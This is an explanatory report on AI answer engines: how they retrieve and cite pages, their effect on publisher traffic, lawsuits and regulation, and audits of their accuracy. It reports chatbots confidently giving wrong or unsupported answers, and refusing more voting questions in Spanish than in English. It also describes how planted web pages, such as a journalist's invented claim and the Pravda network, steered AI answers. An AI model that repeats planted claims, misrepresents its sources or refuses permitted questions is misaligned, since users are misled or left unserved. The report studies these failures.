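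It is harder for outsiders to see how an engine chooses passages from those pages. One Google patent describes software that groups results by theme and has a language model summarize each theme from several documents. Search Engine Journal noted that this closely matches a Google executive's description of AI Mode, but a patent doesn't prove that a company uses the method. *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* (Southern, 2026) reported in December that new documents explain how AI search picks pages, so more is now known about this step. Still, the companies do not publish their ranking formulas. Users can see which pages an answer cites but not which passages the model received. For the sleep question, it matters a good deal whether those passages came from an independent test or from the firm that sells the ring.

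The generator then writes the answer from the passages. Google uses a custom version of its Gemini model for this.

Finally, the software attaches the links. The model can cite numbered passages as it writes, as in many company chatbots, or the software can let it finish and then look for pages that match each sentence. The finished answer looks the same either way, but with the second method a link shows only that some page resembles the sentence, which the model may have written from parametric memory.

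The typical AI summary Pew examined was 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. If a summary used three sources equally, each would account for a sentence or two.

### The products and how they make money

WebGPT had shown by the end of 2021 that a model could search, read and cite. The commercial versions followed within a few years.

| Product | Launch | Main income |
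|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | December 2022 | Subscriptions |
| Bing chat, later renamed Copilot | February 2023 | Advertising and subscriptions |
| Google's AI Overviews | May 2024 in the United States | Advertising |
| ChatGPT search | October 2024 | Subscriptions, and advertising since 2026 |
| Google's AI Mode | May 2025 in the United States | Advertising |

Perplexity released its answer engine, with citations as the main selling point, a week after the release of ChatGPT, which could not yet search the web. Two months later, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to Bing, hoping to take business from Google, but it took very little. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, put Google's share of the world search market at about 90%.

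Google, which had more to lose from changing its results page, tested written summaries with volunteers for a year before making AI Overviews a standard part of search for Americans. By early 2025 it had extended them to more than 100 countries. It tested AI Mode for only about three months before launching it in the United States, according to Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. In May 2026, Google announced further changes that build AI agents into search. OpenAI offered ChatGPT search to paying customers first and opened it to everyone by early 2025.

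Google's and OpenAI's usage figures measure different things. Google's AI Overviews reached 1.5 billion people a month by mid-2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, but that figure counts people who were shown a summary when they used Google. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, many of whom were not searching for anything. The share of searches that show AI Overviews may be a better measure of their reach. Pew found them on 18% of searches in March 2025, and a study of American desktop users in early 2026 found them on about 42%, though part of that increase may be due to differences between the two samples.

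Revenue is more lopsided. Google's search business took in roughly $225 billion in 2025, almost all of it from advertising. Press reports in September 2025 put Perplexity's revenue at close to $200 million a year, which Google's search business earns in about eight hours. Google does not separately report revenue from AI Overviews, but it had put advertisements in both AI Overviews and AI Mode by September 2025, according to *Googles AI Mode* (2025), a briefing from Silverchair, a company that hosts academic journals. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and was offering advertisers automated bidding by August, Search Engine Land reported.

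Retrieval matters to all these businesses because it lets them sell answers about current facts, such as which smart rings are on sale and what they cost. Advertisers pay well to appear beside that kind of question. Citations give readers a reason to trust the answers. Google and Microsoft also sell retrieval by itself, as a "grounding" service that lets other developers' models use their search results.

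Google also has a cost advantage, because it has already paid for its index with two decades of advertising revenue. A rival without a large index has to build one or pay for someone else's results.

### What happens to the clicks

For most of those two decades, websites let Google copy their pages because Google sent them visitors. A visitor might see an advertisement, buy a subscription or come back the next day. A written answer uses the page but may not send anyone to it.

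Pew's researchers studied this with 900 American adults who had installed an app that recorded their browsing and who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. In April the researchers repeated the searches to see which ones produced an AI summary, then looked at what each person had done after the original search.

| What the user did next | No AI summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 15% | 8% |
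| Clicked a link in the summary | – | 1% |
| Ended the browsing session | 16% | 26% |

People seldom used the citations, which is bad for the cited sites and means that few readers checked the summary against its sources.

Google called the study's method flawed and its set of searches "not representative of Search traffic", according to PPC Land. Google had a point about whether the summaries caused people to click less, though not about the whole study. Long questions produce more summaries than short ones, and people who type them may click less anyway. Someone who asks why the sky is blue wants a sentence, unlike someone who searches for "facebook" to reach the site. Because Google's summaries change, some that Pew found in April may not have been there in March.

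An experiment can separate the effect of an AI summary from the effect of the question that triggered it. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. In one randomly chosen group, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group saw Google as usual. Participants generally did not realize what the extension was changing.

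On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, while people whose extension had hidden it made 0.61. The overview therefore reduced clicks by about 38%, and it raised the share of searches with no clicks by a third. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Since overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, the loss is roughly one website visit per ten searches.

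Pew's drop from 15% to 8% is proportionally a little larger, so the kind of question may have exaggerated Pew's result, but probably not by much.

Although unpaid clicks fell with the overviews, Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on Google's advertisements or in how often people searched. In a survey afterwards, participants whose overviews had been removed reported being just as satisfied and finding information just as easily as those who still had them. This is some evidence against Google's claim that the feature helps users, but two weeks is a short time, and people may not notice a small saving of effort on each search.

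Google also argues that the remaining clicks are worth more because people who click after reading a summary are more interested. Writing on the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen reported that visitors in the two groups stayed on pages for similar lengths of time and were equally likely to leave immediately. They updated their figure for lost clicks to 39.8%. Links inside the overviews brought only about 8% of all clicks.

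These results come from a preliminary draft and cover active users of desktop computers, so behaviour on phones may differ. Evidence from Wikipedia covers far more people but is weaker on causes. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared how many visitors search engines sent to each version of about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French. English Wikipedia has many American readers, who had AI Overviews from May 2024, while most readers of the German and French versions lived in countries that did not get them until 2025. After May, search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

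Around 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect fell on American readers, their visits would have fallen by 12 to 14%. The true drop is probably smaller, because Google extended the overviews to other countries during the same year. The method also can't rule out another change that affected English readers more, such as faster growth in ChatGPT use.

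Publishers have blamed AI Overviews for larger losses than this. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. But AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct visits to news sites also fell after May 2024, which changes to a search page can't easily explain. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024. AI Overviews have taken a substantial number of visits from publishers, but the news business was also losing readers for other reasons.

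On December 1, 2026, Google began showing site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. It announced that half of the sites that appear there daily have a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a click) in those features than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a number of publishers' sites and found a lower rate in the AI features at most of them. A ten-site check in Southern (2026), *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, also gave a much lower rate there. Ten sites are too few to refute Google's claim, which would be consistent with lower rates at the other half of sites. Click-through rates don't measure how many visits a site would have received without the summary.

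### Lawsuits and licences

Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so an answer engine may report what a newspaper discovered. The disputes are about the engine copying pages when it builds an index, copying passages again when it puts them in a prompt, and writing answers that may follow the original closely enough to replace it. Lawsuits over training instead concern text that a developer used before anyone asked a question.

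Dow Jones and the *New York Post*, both owned by News Corp, sued Perplexity on these grounds in October 2024. They quoted Perplexity's marketing, which had invited users to "skip the links". They also claimed that Perplexity violated trademark law by attributing invented passages to their newspapers. Encyclopaedia Britannica and *The New York Times* sued Perplexity in 2025. In February 2025, a group of publishers sued Cohere, where Patrick Lewis had worked. In November, a judge refused to dismiss their claim that Cohere's summaries were close enough to the originals to infringe copyright.

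Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, filed an antitrust suit against Google on September 12, 2025. According to PPC Land, Penske alleges that Google coerces publishers into supplying content to its AI systems, since a site that tries to block them risks losing search traffic. A small company like Perplexity can't apply that pressure, because a newspaper loses little by blocking it.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment could matter in such cases because courts weighing a fair use claim consider whether the new product replaces the original in the market. The experiment is evidence that summaries replace visits, though the researchers caution that it does not show whether any particular answer breaks the law.

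Some publishers, including some that have sued AI companies, have sold licences to their content. In May 2024, News Corp signed an agreement with OpenAI that could be worth $250 million or more over five years, according to its own *Wall Street Journal*. A few months later, News Corp subsidiaries sued Perplexity. Earlier that year, Reddit agreed to sell Google access to its users' posts, reportedly for $60 million a year. Perplexity offered publishers a share of its advertising revenue.

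These payments go mainly to large publishers, because a travel blogger has no lawyers and little content that Google couldn't get elsewhere. They also don't replace everything a publisher gains from a visit, such as the chance to sign up a subscriber. Agarwal and Sen suggest this may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its licence with Google.

### Regulators and the right to opt out

Until 2026, publishers had no good way to refuse AI Overviews. Google used the same crawler for them as for ordinary search, so a site that blocked the crawler would disappear from the search results. A site could forbid Google to show snippets, but that also made its ordinary links less attractive.

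The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 over concerns that Google used publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them opt out (Fortune, 2025). The European Publishers Council filed a formal complaint two months later, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026). The Commission has no legal deadline for completing such investigations.

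Britain moved faster, under a law that lets its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) write rules for a company with entrenched market power. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on June 3, obliges Google to let publishers withhold pages from its AI features while staying in ordinary search. Google may not lower a site's ranking for withholding pages. It must also credit sources with clear links and show publishers how users interact with their pages in AI answers. The CMA gave Google nine months to make all the changes.

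The final rules cover training and fine-tuning as well as grounding. Publishers had argued that if they could withdraw only from grounding, Google might fine-tune its model on their articles instead. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggest that fine-tuning would have been a poor way to teach a model the news, but publishers had little reason to rely on that.

Google released its opt-out control worldwide, not just in Britain, by the end of August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*). Many publishers hesitated. In November, some wanted to know first how many clicks they would risk (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). One site that did opt out estimated that AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of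 Its Clicks*). It may have gained some visits through its ordinary listings in exchange.

Agarwal and Sen point out a more basic limitation of opting out. If one recipe site withdraws, Google can still write a summary from other recipe sites, and users who read it are still less likely to click on anything. The site that withdrew loses its citation and gets few of its visitors back. Publishers would have to leave together to change this, but each gains by staying while the others leave.

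The CMA has also tried to give Google's rivals a better chance. In *Google's general search services* (2026), a consultation that opened in September, it proposed new rules on how people choose a search engine. The plan includes a screen with 12 options in Chrome, which could include AI assistants, according to Rijo's *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (2026). The CMA was still analysing the responses in late October.

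### Pages written for AI answers

In May 2024, within days of the American launch, an AI Overview advised a user to mix glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The suggestion came from an old joke on Reddit. Another overview recommended eating a small rock every day. That advice came from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that a geology software company had put on its website.

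Google's head of search, Liz Reid, said that AI Overviews generally do not invent things the way other chatbots might. She blamed errors on misread questions, misread web pages and a lack of good pages on some subjects. Hardly anyone has written seriously about how many rocks to eat, for example, so the system drew on a joke. Her defence was reasonable, but it also describes the weakness of grounding. The glue answer was faithful to its source, so following the source more closely would have produced the same bad advice.

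Those pages were accidents, but other people publish pages because they want an answer engine to repeat them. People have tried to get into search results for as long as a place there has been worth money, but a written answer raises the reward. A page of ten links gives ten companies some chance of a visit, while an answer about sleep trackers may recommend two brands, and most readers will never see the rest. A company can profit from being named even if nobody clicks. An industry now advises businesses on how to appear in AI answers, and much of its advice is honest guidance about writing clearly. Google warns in *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* that mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate its AI responses violates its spam policy.

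In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain got a false claim into AI answers with a single page on his personal website. The page said that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters and cited a championship he had invented. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim to people who asked about the subject, though Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. As with the rocks, no other page covered the question. Germain's claim was harmless, but a company selling a new dietary supplement could mislead people in the same way, because no one else has written much about the product.

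A political case is better known but harder to interpret. The Pravda network, a group of sites with few human readers, copies pro-Russian articles, about 3.6 million in 2024 by one estimate. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. In a study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, researchers asked four chatbots a different set of questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network, mostly on topics that reliable outlets had barely covered. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was spreading, which would raise its figure. The second study suggests that the volume of articles matters less than the lack of better sources to retrieve.

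For ordinary questions, the sources behind AI answers look no worse than those behind standard search. In Pew's data, 6% of the links in AI summaries went to government sites, compared with 2% in standard results, and news sites accounted for 5% of each. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied about a sixth of the links in both. The difference is in how the sources are presented. A search page lists a Reddit joke under Reddit's name, next to nine other results, while an AI answer restates it in the same calm tone as the rest and puts the name in a link. People followed such links on about one visit in a hundred.

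The mix could also get worse. Testing sleep trackers properly means buying them and wearing them for weeks, and a site that pays for this with advertising needs visitors. A manufacturer's page doesn't, because the manufacturer makes its money selling rings. If review sites close or withdraw their pages, more of what answer engines cite will come from the people selling the rings. Agarwal and Sen mention the risk that answers will deteriorate if good publishers withhold their work, but this is still conjecture, and the Pew figures predate Google's opt-out.

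## How accurate are these products, and do readers check them?

The cleanest way to measure how retrieval affects accuracy is to give one model the same questions with web search on and then off. Comparing two products can't isolate this effect, because one may have a better model. A single bad answer, such as an AI Overview that recommends glue on pizza, doesn't show how often answer engines are wrong or whether they would be wrong more often without search.

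### The same model with search on and off

OpenAI ran this test for the GPT-5 system card, the technical report it released with that model in August 2025. The models wrote long answers to prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact has prompts for detailed explanations of concepts or objects, including people and places, and FActScore has prompts for biographies. A grading model with web access then checked the claims. The table combines OpenAI's results with and without browsing and gives the percentage of claims that were wrong.

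| Model | Search | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | Off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | On | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | Off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o3 | On | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | Off | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | On | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Search helped most with biographies. Without search, o3 got almost a quarter of its claims about people wrong, compared with about one in 18 with search. Biographies are full of rarely repeated facts, such as dates and job titles, that models tend to invent. Many web pages explain common concepts, so models can learn them in training and search had less to add. On these, o4-mini did slightly worse with search.

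GPT-5 without search also made fewer errors than o3 with search on all three sets of prompts. In 2025, someone using o3 without search would have avoided more errors by switching to GPT-5 than by turning on search.

Benchmark prompts seem easier than real ones. When OpenAI checked answers to ChatGPT users' prompts with browsing on, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 1% or less on the benchmarks in the table. The figure for o3 was 12.7%.

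These are a company's figures for its own models. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test using factual questions people had asked chatbots, such as whether someone allergic to azithromycin can take amoxicillin. Software split each answer into claims, searched Google for evidence on each one and used a small OpenAI model to judge whether the evidence supported it. A score of 1 would mean every claim passed.

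| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

The researchers had expected search to help all three, but only Gemini's gain was statistically significant. They tested only for improvement, so their results don't show whether Claude's drop was more than chance. Source quality doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini gained the most, even though 63% of the informational websites it retrieved for these questions had a high credibility rating, the lowest share of the three.

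The test probably understates the value of search. People asked these questions between 2023 and 2025, so models released in 2026 could have learned many of the answers in training. An automatic checker also makes mistakes, which can hide small differences between models.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains why a fair test is hard to build. A question certainly requires search only if the answer is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results, and nobody can guarantee both for several models with different training cutoffs. The leaderboard therefore uses obscure subjects and questions that combine several facts. The choice of questions affects the result, since retrieval will look almost useless on a test of common knowledge and essential on a test of last night's football scores.

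Weaker models seem to gain more from retrieval. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested models on a different task, finding hallucinations in existing text. Web search improved the strongest models only marginally. It helped weaker models more, though some still did worse than the best models without search. In 2021, Shuster and colleagues measured a steep fall in hallucination after adding retrieval to a model far smaller than current ones, which have much less room for a drop of that size on ordinary questions.

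According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations to research papers wrong without internet access. That was half GPT-4o's error rate, but still far too high for a literature review.

### Do the links support the sentences?

A model can answer correctly and still attach a link that doesn't support the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, were the first to measure this on a large scale. They put 1,450 questions to four early answer engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had people check the sentences against the pages they cited. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Both figures weight the four products equally, so YouChat's rate of only 11%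 for supported sentences lowered the first average considerably.

Answers that evaluators found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. When an engine copied closely from its sources, its answers were easy to verify but often awkward to read.

Those products have since changed or closed. More recently, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. It searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions from OpenAI. It did this in late 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in early 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

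About 91% of the Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the pages they linked to. A third of all claims lacked support. Gemini 3 was more accurate than the older model, but its answers were harder to verify. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%.

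The 39% is probably too harsh. Many of Google's links lead to a specific passage, and Oumi compared the overview with that passage alone, so the missing support might be elsewhere on the page. Oumi also used its own unreleased model to judge support, and checked the model's judgments by hand on only a small sample. The 91% may be too high, since it covers only the answer to the question, not the overview's other facts.

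Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points of the same result on Google's own corrected version. This reply addresses the complaint about mistakes better than the one about realism.

### Legal research tools

Law seemed well suited to retrieval because publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters already owned well-organized collections of cases and statutes, and lawyers are used to checking citations. LexisNexis advertised its tool as providing "hallucination-free" linked legal citations.

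For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three such tools in 2024. They counted a response as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no proper support.

By this definition, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43%. Despite their similar hallucination rates, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60%.

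Some questions contained false premises. One asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the 2015 case that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States, when she had joined the majority. Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers used it. Both results could be right, since few lawyers ask questions like the one about Ginsburg. But corrections matter most when a lawyer misremembers a case and asks a question based on that mistake.

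The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that retrieval helped, though the legal tools also differed from GPT-4 in other ways. The results still contradict the tools' advertising. A law firm whose tool invents something on one question in six has to check every citation.

### News

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar. They took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%.

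Most of the tools rarely indicated uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but it indicated uncertainty in only 15 of its responses and never declined to answer.

The researchers had picked excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. This guaranteed Google a perfect score, which makes the failures more striking but means the test can't fairly compare the two kinds of search. The task was also unusual, because most people who want news ask what happened rather than paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it.

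The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a test that was closer to normal use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and how well they separated fact from opinion.

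The EBU found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death and the election of his successor.

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the headline figure is a poor guide to any of the four. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because the assistants compete with them for audiences. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible, which gave them another way to fail on sourcing.

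The EBU was still citing these figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Voting before the 2026 midterms

A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that the rules differ across the 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change with each election.

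On November 2, 2026, the day before the US midterms, NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The story drew on research by a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder describes the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). A consultancy did the research, taking questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to reflect what people type. It put questions about 63 close races to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode.

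In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or contained a factual error. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

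The products refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic said the researchers had run part of the test through its developer service, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those results with Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI's objection, which does not address the wrong deadlines, was to an experiment that sought "to elicit a particular response". This seems to refer to NPR's own test of whether chatbots would suggest candidates.

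The error rate in another audit depends heavily on how an error is defined. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general voting questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. Answers that could meaningfully mislead a voter made up 12%, and 6% were inaccurate rather than outdated.

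CyberScoop reported that the error rates of two models had fallen to zero in repeat tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But when asked about candidates in primaries for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time, so a voter could miss a candidate even if the answer contained no false statements. Links to a state election website appeared in under 40% of cases.

### Why these numbers don't make a league table

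Suppose the invented Tarnbrook shop's chatbot answers a question about returns in three sentences. The first two say that refunds are available for 14 days and store credit until day 60, and both facts are on the linked page. The third says that card refunds take a few days to arrive, which is true but isn't on the page. Liu, Zhang and Liang's method would count two of the three sentences as supported. Oumi's would fail the whole answer because of the third sentence. The voting audit's method would pass the answer because nothing in it is false.

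The choice of unit matters even when everyone agrees on what an error is. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The same product could therefore be wrong 5% of the time by one measure and 40% by another. Errors also differ in seriousness. In OpenAI's test on ChatGPT users' prompts, GPT-5 made about one wrong claim for every three answers, but fewer than one answer in 20 contained a major error.

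Abstention complicates things further. OpenAI gives the scores of two small models on SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but almost three times the error rate. If an audit reports only one of these measures, the ranking depends on which one it reports.

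Search settings also affect scores. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that o3 scored better there than in its original system card because browsing was switched off in the earlier test. A reader who saw both scores could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

The questions vary as much as the scoring. Magesh and colleagues included false premises, the Tow Center used excerpts that Google could find, and SimpleQA is meant to be difficult. None of these sets measures how often a typical user gets a wrong answer. The audits also ran from 2023 to late 2026, and companies have replaced most of the models tested. The Westlaw tool's 33% in 2024 and Claude's one in three in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the products serve different purposes and are separated by two years of development.

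Most of these tests don't compare AI answers with ordinary search. A voter who reads a page of links can also find last year's deadline, and without measuring how often that happens, the audits can't show that AI answers are worse than search results.

### What has improved

Results from the same study are safer to compare. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the EBU project. OpenAI's error rates on ChatGPT users' prompts fell by almost two-thirds between o3 and GPT-5. AI Overviews became more accurate when Google changed models, although their links became less useful.

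The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports NewsGuard's finding that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts in which they correctly rejected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, while the share they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The chatbots had started answering questions they used to avoid, in many cases because they could now search the web.

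OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a more targeted remedy for questions about voting. When Americans ask about polling places or registration, ChatGPT is meant to show information compiled by the nonprofit Democracy Works. Retrieving from a small, maintained source, much like Tarnbrook's index, instead of the open web should suit questions with one official answer.

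### Links make people trust answers, even bad links

Citations only protect readers if readers treat good and bad ones differently. Two experiments suggest that they don't.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The questions ranged from gun control to how often adults need vaccines. The study presented the same information as AI search to some participants and as ordinary search to others. Participants then rated how accurate, believable and complete the information seemed, among other things.

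On average, people trusted the AI version less, although the wording was identical. Adding reference links raised their trust and made them more willing to share the answer with a friend. Broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. The links had a larger effect on people with less education.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had a commercial chatbot answer participants' questions with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, which may be due both to what they found and to doubtful people being more likely to check.

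The WebGPT researchers had predicted in 2021 that citations would make their model seem more authoritative than it was. Both experiments measured opinions about answers in a study, and people may be more careful when their own health or money is at stake. Still, if an invented link raises trust as much as a real one, most people must be reacting to seeing a link and not to the source's content.

### How often do people open the links?

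Pew's browsing records show that people clicked a link inside an AI summary on about 1% of visits. Survey figures are much higher and vary from one survey to another.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of respondents across 27 markets in the Reuters Institute's 2026 annual survey of news audiences said they always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports 42% from the same survey.

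The 42% and 4% figures are consistent, because the 42% covers only people who use chatbots for news. They were about 10% of respondents, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%. The 4% is small mainly because few people get news this way, so it is poor evidence that chatbot users ignore links. The gap between 4% and 19% exists partly because many more people use search engines.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people who had seen AI answers on search pages said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reported that one in four ChatGPT users in Britain said they click through.

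People probably overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. They may also be thinking of the occasions that mattered to them. The Reuters Institute found that many people verify answers about health and politics through traditional sources, which they can do by visiting a news site directly, without clicking the AI summary's links. But these explanations don't fully account for the gap between the third of people who say they check and the one visit in a hundred that includes a click on those links, so most answers go unchecked.

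### Do they catch mistakes?

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. Those with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer searches and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was reliable, but when it was wrong, they tended to accept the error and did worse.

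*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials with 2,858 people in Britain. People who asked a chatbot about political issues came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent as people who searched the internet themselves.

The results are consistent with each other if the chatbots in the British trials were usually right. An answer engine saves time on questions it answers well, but when it makes a mistake, users lose their main chance of noticing because they no longer see several sources that might disagree.

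In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues used colours to mark statements the model was less sure about, and people caught far more of the errors and made better decisions. Li and Aral tested a similar design and found that it made people less willing to trust or share the answers, even when some of the highlighting signalled high confidence. A company that adds such warnings may therefore help its users but make its product less appealing to them. Adding links, by contrast, increases trust whether or not the links are any good.

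## Why do systems with sources still make things up?

A RAG system can go wrong at any step from processing the question to linking to a source. Sometimes the retriever misses the necessary information, and sometimes the model receives it but misuses it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *Sufficient Context* by labelling whether the passages retrieved for each question contained enough information to answer it.

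Passages count as sufficient if a reader could work out a plausible answer from them, whether or not that answer is true. If the index of Tarnbrook, the invented camping shop, holds only last year's returns policy, the passage promising 30 days is sufficient for a question about refunds, but wrong. Because the label doesn't require knowing the correct answer, software can apply it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, labelled 93% of 115 test questions the same way people did.

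### The right passage is missing

Joren and colleagues applied the labels to three sets of questions used in research. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time. People had picked its web pages by hand, yet the text was sufficient to answer only 77% of the questions. The figure was about 44% for HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where a question often needs facts from several documents.

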